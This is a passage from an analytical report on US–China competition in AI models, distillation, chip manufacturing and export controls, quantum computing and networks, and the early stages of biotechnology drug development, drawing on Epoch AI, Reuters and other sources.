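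The gap may also become harder to measure. The House committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, testers abroad could no longer run those models on their own machines, the way CAISI ran GLM-5.2.

### How much of the catching up is distillation

A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap in AI models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, and described distillation as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

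Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its findings, in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (November 2026), leave little doubt that training Chinese models on the output of American ones, a form of distillation, is widespread. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. In 2025 Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Chinese companies have since built software to automate the process. Government documents encourage distillation but contain no instruction to use American models.

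None of this is illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. More seriously, the House committee accuses major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers. Beijing rejects such charges.

These documents show that Chinese developers distill American models, but not how much this has narrowed the gap. The examples mostly concern particular skills in smaller models, and a distilled model doesn't inherit everything its teacher can do. Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since autumn 2025. Distillation could explain this, but so could the fact that following is easier than leading, or heavier tuning for popular benchmarks, as scaling01 points out. China's limited supply of advanced chips makes it harder for its companies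 to catch up.

If distillation is the main cause, faster American progress would also give Chinese developers better models to learn from, and stopping the fraudulent accounts would protect the US lead more directly than speeding up. China would also struggle to overtake the US this way, because a model trained on another model's answers depends on that model's progress. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation could stifle original work.

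### Cost and the spread of open-weight models

A model that is six months behind can still win customers if it is cheap enough. The think tank report translated by 虎嗅网 found Chinese models selling for as little as one-seventeenth of the price of American ones. CAISI found a smaller advantage when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on the cost of tasks that both solved. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher across the seven. The price per word can be a poor guide to total cost, because some models use many more words to finish the same task.

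Competitive Chinese models are also coming from more than a few well-known companies. In the *Fortune* article *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese firms with competitive models, while the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025 and within a year had nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all users, but the House committee also found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy, mainly because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best. Some releases have drawn less interest. A month after its launch in November 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same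 age, according to CAISI (2025), which also found Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English.

An American lead at the frontier therefore doesn't keep a capability scarce for long. Once a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, American companies, foreign governments and criminals can run it, and nobody can recall the copies. Until then, the lead gives defenders time to prepare. Before GLM-5.3 arrived, Anthropic had given selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

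## Leading in chips and computing power

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the best American AI models even though China has only about a seventh of the United States' computing power. The shortage comes from weaknesses in China's chip manufacturing, which US export controls make worse. To lead in AI chip production, a country needs good design, machines, factories, memory, packaging and software, all at large scale, and weakness at any one step limits total output. No country, including the United States, is strongest at every step.

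### How far Huawei is behind Nvidia

Huawei is China's leading AI chip designer, so its position is a fair guide to the country's. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Huawei with Nvidia.

| Estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip (quadrillion 4-bit operations a second) | 2 | 13.5 |
| Memory bandwidth of that chip (terabytes a second) | 4 | 8 |
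| Transistors per square millimeter, newest process | 113 million | 224 million |
| Total output in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with roughly a seventh of the speed on paper, so their combined computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range is 6%. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The gap is smaller per dollar. If the Ascend costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

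### From lithography to software

Much of the difference comes from lithography. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines can print finer patterns because their light has a very short wavelength, but export restrictions keep ASML from selling them to China. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, uses older machines and prints each fine layer in several passes, which is slower, costs more and makes errors more likely. SMIC's best process fits half as many transistors per square millimeter as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold advantage through 2030, and doesn't expect China to have advanced lithography machines of its own before then.

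SMIC also has a lower yield, which is the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work. Defects are scattered across a wafer, so a larger chip is more likely to contain one. If a process leaves D fatal defects per square centimeter, a chip with an area of A square centimeters has a probability of about e^(−DA) of working. At a hypothetical rate of one fatal defect per five square centimeters, a 6.65-square-centimeter piece of silicon, as in Huawei's 2025 flagship, would work 26% of the time, and a 4-square-centimeter piece, as in the Ascend 950, 45% of the time. This is probably why Huawei chose smaller pieces as it came to depend more on SMIC. SMIC is also slower, taking about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend chips, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue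 this year*.

The tightest bottleneck for Chinese AI chipmakers is high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers stack memory chips and place them beside the processor so that it doesn't sit idle waiting for data. Before US controls on this memory took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, while 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled memory and 750,000 use a slower kind that suits only part of the work of answering users.

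According to Epoch AI, China's main memory maker, CXMT, is two generations behind. *Escape Velocity*, a more favorable assessment by the analyst firm Futurum, puts it one generation behind. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's.

Packaging joins the processors and memory into one unit, and Huawei hopes it will make up for weaker processors. The company plans to quadruple the speed of its chips by late 2028, but SMIC's next process will raise transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the gain must therefore come from putting more or larger pieces of silicon into each package, which makes packages more likely to fail and each failure more expensive. Huawei also connects more chips into one system. Its next system links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, though data traveling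 between distant chips may have to pass through congested links. Epoch AI considers these large systems Huawei's most competitive area.

The chips also need software that spreads the work across thousands of them. Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable".

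Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to power training, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

Epoch AI also considered an optimistic scenario in which China's capacity to make high-bandwidth memory grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

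### Where China is ahead

China is much stronger outside the most advanced chips. Its factories make older-generation chips in very large volumes for products such as cars and household appliances. It also leads research on power semiconductors, which control and convert electric current.

China has chokepoints too. It holds about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, and more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to US chipmakers comes from China, according to Ruberry (2026) in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*. Even 5% can matter, because a factory may have to stop if it lacks one cheap material that nobody else sells. These supplies give Beijing a way to retaliate against export controls, but they don't give Huawei better memory. China is also the more vulnerable country, with 2.7 times the United States' exposure to disruptions in the semiconductor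 supply, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### Shares of the world's AI compute

The United States has 72% of the world's AI compute, China 9.9% and the European Union 5.1%, according to EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026). Epoch AI gets nearly the same figures for the United States and China by counting chips acquired since 2022. It uses customs records, which show where most advanced AI chips end up because nearly all of them go through Taiwan for packaging, and adds the chips that China makes itself.

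何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, which is larger than its share of computing power. The average AI chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The gap in computing power between the United States and China is growing, because the United States accounted for 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026.

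These shares are rough estimates. Customs records can miss smuggled chips, and they show where a chip is rather than who uses it. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on verified Chinese computing systems as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China's infrastructure is opaque. The unit of measurement, H100 equivalents, counts only a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. This undervalues chips such as Nvidia's H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, which is useful for answering users. Only very large errors would change the ranking, because even if China had twice as much compute as estimated, it would still have less than a third of the American total.

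The largest sites show a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Investment and electricity

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The Chinese figure is probably too low, as The Next Web points out in its report on Stanford's AI Index. Databases of private capital leave out the Chinese government's investments through guidance funds and other state vehicles. But even if the state had invested ten times as much as private investors, the Chinese total would be about $136 billion, less than half of American private investment. Chinese companies also have less income to reinvest. Epoch AI estimates that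 the six leading ones earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

China has a clear advantage in electricity. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added, according to Senate testimony by Anthropic's head of national security (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). By comparison, all the world's AI data centers have a combined power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, according to The Next Web. Much of the new Chinese capacity is solar and wind, which don't generate power around the clock. But China's reserve margin, the capacity beyond what peak demand requires, is 80% to 100%, compared with about 15% on a typical US regional grid.

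Plentiful electricity lets China run less efficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. In the United States, electricity could become the bottleneck, which is a good reason to build power plants and transmission lines faster, but not a good reason to test AI models less.

### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

US controls restrict both the sale of advanced chips to China and China's ability to make them. The first Trump administration put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and urged the Netherlands to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. Broad controls followed in October 2022, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them a year later. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the limits, and China imported almost $18 billion worth before the Commerce Department began requiring a license for it in April 2025. The US lifted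 that restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the H20.

President Trump's decision to allow sales of the more powerful H200 loosened the controls further. On January 15, 2026, BIS began to judge applications to sell such chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would deny them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters must show that US supply is sufficient. The rule also requires an outside laboratory to test every shipment and buyers to screen remote users.

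Regulators have since approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips, as *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* reports. If all were H200s, which are as fast as H100s at arithmetic, they would provide slightly more compute than Huawei's output for 2026. But approved chips may not be delivered. Earlier in the year, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) described H200 shipments as stalled "in regulatory limbo".

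Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in a Malaysian data center without importing any chips. On May 31, 2026, BIS clarified that companies need a license to ship advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026). Chinese firms could still rent chips in data centers that other companies owned.

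The November 19 rule covers those as well, if the exporter knows that a data center will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, far more than the rule allows without a license.

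Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license, as Morrison Foerster explains, so the full effect won't be visible before 2027. The rule also has a gap, because it regulates chip shipments but not rentals. In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the Commerce Department license remote access directly, but the Senate has not passed it.

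### Delays at Chinese developers

Some of the best evidence that the controls work comes from Chinese companies. Moonshot AI usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes both claims to people familiar with the matter.

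A delay this long would be significant. A model that is five months behind at release is 11 months behind after half a year and 17 after a year, unless its developer or another Chinese company releases a better one in the meantime.

But neither case measures the effect of the controls alone. Moonshot's figure is a forecast for a complete cutoff, whereas the new rule still permits small amounts of compute and larger amounts under license. Z.ai's model was late partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. Z.ai has also found a partial substitute for compute. In late November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, matches models with two to three trillion.

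Chhabra argues that the controls should be judged against where the competition would stand without them. Anthropic benefits from the restrictions because it competes with Chinese developers, but the point is fair. Continued improvement in Chinese models doesn't prove that the controls failed, since the models might have improved faster with more chips.

### Smuggling and rented compute

Smugglers are getting chips into China despite the export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought in chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

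Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many banned chips had been smuggled into China. First, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. It then lowered this total to account for doubtful allegations and raised it by assuming that only about a quarter of the smuggling had been detected, which gave about 530,000. Second, it estimated how many dealers sold banned chips in China and how many chips each one sold, which gave about 700,000. The detection rate is largely a guess and accounts for much of the uncertainty.

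Trade statistics make large-scale chip smuggling to China through a single country plausible. According to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the largest indictment, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents.

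Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. *The China syndrome* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a quarter of China's AI compute comes from such remote access. Adding this to the compute physically in China would raise the country's share of the world total from about 10% to 13%. Together, the estimates for smuggling and rental imply that Chinese companies get about half their compute from these two sources, although the figures may refer to different dates.

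The controls therefore have a real but limited effect. Smuggled chips made up only about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and they can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. The controls have limited China's total compute more clearly than the quality of its best models. China had roughly two million H100 equivalents at that time, enough to train models close to the frontier. The shortage probably matters most for running many experiments at once and serving hundreds of millions of users, which take much more compute.

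### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Critics argue that the controls help Huawei, because Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to buy domestic ones, and their money and technical feedback improve the next generation. Epoch AI thinks this could become self-reinforcing, because developers short of compute have a strong incentive to find and fix the weaknesses of Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei's sales support the argument. The company expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said its Chinese business had "dropped to zero". Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese suppliers will have 86% of the domestic market by 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*.

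Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei already has enough customers but can't make enough chips. IFP argues that Chinese companies can't meet demand for AI chips even in their own market, because the US and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. It also expects Beijing to reserve part of the market for domestic chips whatever Washington does, and Beijing's restrictions on the H20 support that view. American chips would give Chinese developers compute that they can't get at home. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that three million H200s would exceed China's own output until 2028 or 2029.

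Supporters of the controls have the better evidence for this decade. Restrictions on finished chips give Huawei more customers, but restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many chips it can make for them. China also wanted self-reliance before the controls. Its 2017 plan listed high-end chips as a weakness five years before the broad US restrictions. The critics' case becomes stronger after 2030. If Chinese companies learn to build advanced lithography machines, the controls will become much less effective, and the sales Nvidia gave up will have helped fund the Chinese chip industry.

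## Leading in quantum technology

China's weakness in advanced chipmaking matters less in quantum technology, because quantum machines don't need the newest lithography. Many need special refrigerators, which US export controls cover, but Chinese companies now make their own, according to *China's Quantum Computing Hardware*, an analysis on the specialist website PostQuantum.

Quantum technology includes computers, communication networks and sensors, and a country can lead in one while trailing in another, which overall scores don't show. Cheung's *PRC Pulls Ahead in Quantum Communications Security* compares the United States and China on 11 measures as of April 2026 and puts China ahead on five, the United States on four, and neither on two. The *Tech Scorecard* (2026) from SCSP, an American think tank, puts the United States ahead on four of five dimensions.

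### Qubits and errors

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both. Operations called gates change these combinations and link qubits, and a good program makes wrong answers cancel out while right ones reinforce each other. This works only for certain problems, such as simulating molecules or factoring the large numbers that protect much of today's encrypted data.

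Heat, vibration and stray signals easily disturb qubits, which causes errors. Useful programs need hundreds of millions of gates, but on China's Zuchongzhi 3.0, a chip with 105 superconducting qubits, about one in 260 two-qubit gates goes wrong. On Helios, which the American-British company Quantinuum built from 98 electrically charged atoms, about one in 1,270 does.

Engineers therefore use error correction, which spreads the information of one *logical qubit* over many physical qubits. The machine repeatedly measures helper qubits to detect errors without revealing the stored information, and a program works out how to fix them. But the extra qubits also introduce errors, so the method helps only if the physical error rate is below a certain threshold.

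Google's Willow chip passed that test in 2024. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) describes a square patch of 49 data qubits and 48 helper qubits, with four more to remove a particular kind of error. The patch had a "distance" of 7, meaning seven data qubits on each side. Its logical error rate was 0.143% per round of correction, and the rate fell by a factor of about 2.14 each time the distance increased by two. The logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the chip's best physical qubit, according to *An Overview of Josephson Junctions Based QPUs* (2025).

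A year later, the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) did the same with the 107-qubit Zuchongzhi 3.2, but each step divided the error rate by only 1.40. If Willow's factor held, its design would need ten more steps, or a patch of 1,457 physical qubits, to cut the error rate from 0.143% to below one in a million. With a factor of 1.40, even from the same starting point, it would take 22 steps and 5,201 qubits. However, USTC controls one troublesome kind of error with microwave pulses alone, while Google adds wiring for every qubit, so the Chinese design may be easier to enlarge.

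### Why sampling records don't show a useful machine

Most headlines about quantum computers concern a different kind of record, set in a task called random circuit sampling. A machine applies a random sequence of gates to its qubits and reads them out as a string of zeros and ones, then repeats this up to millions of times. Some strings should appear more often than others, and working out which ones takes an enormous amount of computation on an ordinary computer. Physicists chose the task because it is hard for ordinary computers and comparatively easy for quantum ones, not because anyone needs the strings.

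Sampling also tolerates error rates that would ruin a longer calculation. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) reports a fidelity of 0.0662% for USTC's 56-qubit sampling experiment in 2021, which means that roughly one sample in 1,500 came from a run without errors. That is enough to detect a statistical pattern. But fidelity shrinks exponentially as programs get longer, so at the same error rates a program with hundreds of millions of gates would almost never finish correctly.

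Estimates of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary computers also change. In 2019 Google's Sycamore chip took 200 seconds for a task that would have taken a supercomputer an estimated 10,000 years, according to Asia Times. Two years later, after other researchers had found better methods for ordinary computers, USTC estimated the supercomputer's time at 15.9 days.

China is at least level with the United States on such records. *Establishing a New Benchmark in Quantum Computational Advantage* (2024) reports that Zuchongzhi 3.0 sampled larger circuits than Google had, and USTC's light-based Jiuzhang machines hold records on a related task. These are real feats of engineering that require precise control of many qubits or photons at once, but they are becoming common. In September 2026, outside users of IBM's machines reported their own result in *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit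 sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026).

### Logical qubits in 2026

Researchers at IBM and the University of Chicago improved on earlier sampling experiments by making the output checkable. They used 70 logical qubits for a 15-minute computation that no supercomputer could practically reproduce. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026) reports a fidelity of at least 0.349, over 500 times that of USTC's 2021 experiment. But the task was still sampling, and Rojas (2026) points out in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* that the researchers chose it to highlight the gap between quantum and ordinary computers.

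The IBM team's code detects errors in the 70 qubits but doesn't correct them, although Rojas describes the qubits as error-corrected. The team discards the runs that contain errors. That works for short programs, but longer programs leave fewer usable runs.

A count of logical qubits means little unless readers know whether the code corrects errors or only detects them. The American company Infleqtion announced 30 logical qubits made from 80 atoms, using a code that can only detect errors (Ivezic, 2026, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*). Quantinuum has shown 94 logical qubits on its Helios computer with error detection, but only 48 with error correction.

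A better measure is how reliably a machine can compute with its logical qubits, and the American lead is larger by that measure. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues, 2026) reports an error on Helios of about 0.0046% per logical qubit per round of correction, and 0.028% per operation on two logical qubits. In November, *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reported a record failure rate of 0.0005% for the same machine.

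Chinese groups reached this stage in the summer of 2026. Zhejiang University presented *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) in June, and USTC followed in July with *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Lin's team believes it was the first to build a full set of one important class of logical gates from such operations, with repeated error checks and without discarding any runs. Its logical CNOT, a gate that flips one qubit depending on the state of another, had an average fidelity of 64.3%. This figure isn't directly comparable with Quantinuum's, because it includes errors in preparing and reading out the qubits, which Quantinuum's method largely excludes, and because the two machines work very differently. But a logical gate that is wrong about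 a third of the time is still far from usable in a long program.

### The distance to a useful computer

Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, compared four American-built machines on one scale. They ran random programs of different sizes and looked for the largest that each machine could run while keeping at least 61% of the signal. They checked the results without a supercomputer by using "mirror" programs, which run a computation and then undo it, so that the correct output is known.

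| Machine | Physical qubits | Largest program (operations) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 105 | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | 156 | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum H2-1 | 56 | 1,320 | 353 |
| Quantinuum Helios | 98 | 1,504 | 303 |
| Needed to break RSA-2048 encryption in five days | not applicable | 250 million | 5,700 |

Quantinuum's machines run larger programs because any two of their qubits can interact, while Google's and IBM's qubits interact only with their neighbors. Several Quantinuum employees co-wrote the benchmark, but its ranking matches the machines' published error rates.

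All four machines are much further from the target in the last row than from each other. If scores kept doubling every 1.4 years at Quantinuum and every 2.1 years at IBM, unprotected qubits would not reach the target until 2050 to 2070, and Proctor and colleagues expect that growth to level off earlier. Error correction could be much faster, but it is at an early stage. When the team ran the test on Helios with a simple error-correcting code, the largest program shrank from 1,504 operations to 40, because correction uses up qubits and adds steps. Today's best machines have about 100 physical qubits, and Google estimated in March 2026 that breaking a common form of elliptic-curve encryption would take nearly 500,000.

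Nobody has published such a score for a Chinese machine in the same comparison, but Proctor and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a machine with a physical error rate of ε can run about 1/(2ε) operations. For Zuchongzhi 3.0 that is about 130, in the same range as Willow and IBM's chip and far below Helios.

The United States therefore has a capability lead in quantum computing, of about a year in error correction on superconducting chips and probably more in logical operations. China is a clear second. Europe has its own manufacturers, including IQM in Finland and Pasqal in France, and some of Quantinuum's researchers work in London. But none of the results above came from a machine built in continental Europe. Europe's strength is in research, where Delft ranks first among institutions. No country has a production lead, because nobody makes useful quantum computers yet.

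Secrecy makes this less certain. PostQuantum's analyst cites suggestions that Chinese publications lag behind actual progress by 18 to 24 months, but could not verify them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (2025) credits the United States with a lead in most quantum research, but the commission assumes that China hides its most advanced programs. If China is two years ahead of what it publishes, that could erase the American lead. China would still be unlikely to have a code-breaking machine, because two years of progress at Quantinuum's past pace would bring less than a threefold improvement, and the remaining gap is a factor of more than 100,000.

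### China's quantum networks

China's clearest lead is in quantum key distribution, a way for two people to agree on a secret key for encrypting messages. In the simplest version, the sender encodes each random bit in a single particle of light, choosing at random between two incompatible encodings. The receiver also chooses at random how to measure each particle. The two then compare their choices, though not the bits themselves, and keep the bits for which the choices matched. An eavesdropper who measures the particles will disturb some of them, so the sender and receiver compare a sample of the bits they kept and throw the key away if they find too many errors.

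Optical fiber absorbs most of the light over a few hundred kilometers, and ordinary amplifiers would destroy the quantum information. China's long fiber lines therefore send keys through relay stations, as on the 2,000-kilometer link between Beijing and Shanghai that opened in 2017. Satellites avoid much of the loss because light travels most of the way through empty space. China launched the first satellite for such experiments, Micius, in 2016, and has since tested a satellite link between Beijing and South Africa. China's network connects government offices, banks and research centers, and Cheung writes that no Western country operates anything comparable.

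This is a lead in production, but Western governments have mostly chosen not to contest it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advise against relying on quantum key distribution for government secrets, and the French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies consider it suitable only for niche uses. Quantum key distribution needs special equipment and a separate method of verifying who is at the other end of the line. Anyone who controls a relay station can read the keys that pass through it, and an attacker can stop the exchange by disturbing the light.

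These agencies prefer post-quantum cryptography, a set of new mathematical methods that should resist attacks by quantum computers and run on existing devices. If the methods are secure, a government can protect its messages without building a quantum network.

Confidence in that mathematics fell slightly in November 2026, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind two of the main US standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by independent cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that it does not break the standards. But the result implies that longer keys would add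 less security than cryptographers had believed, and CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon.

If post-quantum cryptography failed, China's network would become much more valuable. For now, CIRG recommends standardizing more kinds of mathematical encryption and combining methods, so that one failure doesn't expose everything. On December 2, the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum methods, and its guidance kept the lattice standards, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*. They report that US agencies must convert their most important systems by 2030 or 2031 and the rest by 2035. However, Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, gives 2030 for the whole transition.

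The NSA wants encryption changed quickly because adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. The change protects new messages no matter who builds the first code-breaking quantum computer, so a democracy can reduce the damage even if it loses that race. But the change can't protect messages that a rival has already copied.

### Sensors

Quantum sensors use the same sensitivity that makes qubits unreliable. To measure gravity, for example, a sensor drops a cloud of very cold atoms and uses laser pulses to put each atom into a combination of two paths. Gravity changes how the two paths recombine, so the final state of the atoms shows how strong gravity is. Such sensors could find tunnels or help submarines navigate without satellites, but a ship's vibrations can hide a signal that is clear in a laboratory.

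Atomic clocks have long been in practical use, and the American GPS, European Galileo and Chinese BeiDou satellites all carry them. The public evidence on newer sensors is mostly research papers. China leads ASPI's paper counts for gravity sensors, and Gaida and colleagues rank Germany's Max Planck Society second among institutions in that field. But armed forces have good reasons not to publish how well their sensors work, and no country has demonstrated an overall lead.

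### Public and private money

China probably spends the most public money on quantum technology, but nobody outside its government knows how much. The most quoted figure, about $15 billion, is a sum of announcements, which can cover many years, include buildings, or count the same money in both national and local plans. CSIS's *Understanding China's Quest for Quantum Advancement* notes that China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 called for research spending to grow by more than 7% a year. That target doesn't show how much goes to quantum technology. Western programs are easier to trace. The US Congress authorized about $1.2 billion over five years in 2018, and the EU planned €1 billion over ten years for its Quantum Flagship, in addition to national programs. Neither figure covers all public spending on quantum technology, so comparing the Chinese figure with either would exaggerate China's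 advantage.

The United States is stronger in private investment. It has about 300 quantum startups, while China had 153 quantum companies of all kinds in 2024. Investors value PsiQuantum, an American company that plans to build a light-based machine with a million qubits, at about $7 billion. QBoson, which is building China's first factory for light-based quantum chips, raised about $145 million in April 2026. Alibaba and Baidu closed their quantum laboratories in 2023 and 2024, leaving most Chinese work to universities, startups and companies close to the state. This arrangement suits a national communication network, which needs a government customer more than a market, but it gives China fewer companies that could turn a laboratory machine into a product.

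## Leading in biotechnology

In biotechnology, unlike in quantum computing, Chinese companies already turn laboratory results into products that Western firms pay large sums for. The field covers the engineering of living things, including crops and chemical-producing microbes. China's state-owned Syngenta is the world's largest seed and farm chemicals company. But most of the debate over who leads is about medicines.

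### From laboratory to pharmacy

Developing a new medicine usually starts with a target, such as a protein that helps a tumor grow. Researchers look for a molecule that acts on the target, then test it in cells and animals. If it seems safe enough, they try it in people. Phase 1 trials usually involve a few dozen people and mainly check safety and dose. Phase 2 trials test for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials compare it with an existing treatment or a placebo, often in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The process often takes more than ten years, and about nine in ten candidates that enter human trials fail.

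| Stage | China's position |
|---|---|
| Basic research | Ahead in influential papers in many fields, behind the US in patents |
| New candidates entering human trials | Ahead of the US and Europe |
| Clinical trials started | Ahead of the US and Europe |
| New kinds of medicine reaching the world market | Behind, but rising |
| Worldwide sales of new medicines | Well behind |
| Contract research and manufacturing | A leading supplier to US companies |

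China's lead is clearest in the early stages of drug development. In 2025, Chinese companies had 827 new drug candidates first enter human trials, 47.4% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China to the fore in global pharma's hunt for new drugs* (2026). Xinhua is a state news agency and its figures come from a Chinese data company, Pharmcube, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the ranking. With China at 47.4%, the United States could be ahead only if all other countries together had no more than about 5%. *Can AI collaborations power China’s next wave of blockbuster drug deals?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a lower figure from a Chinese drug official, 30% of all new therapies in development. That total probably includes many candidates that entered trials years ago, when China's share was smaller.

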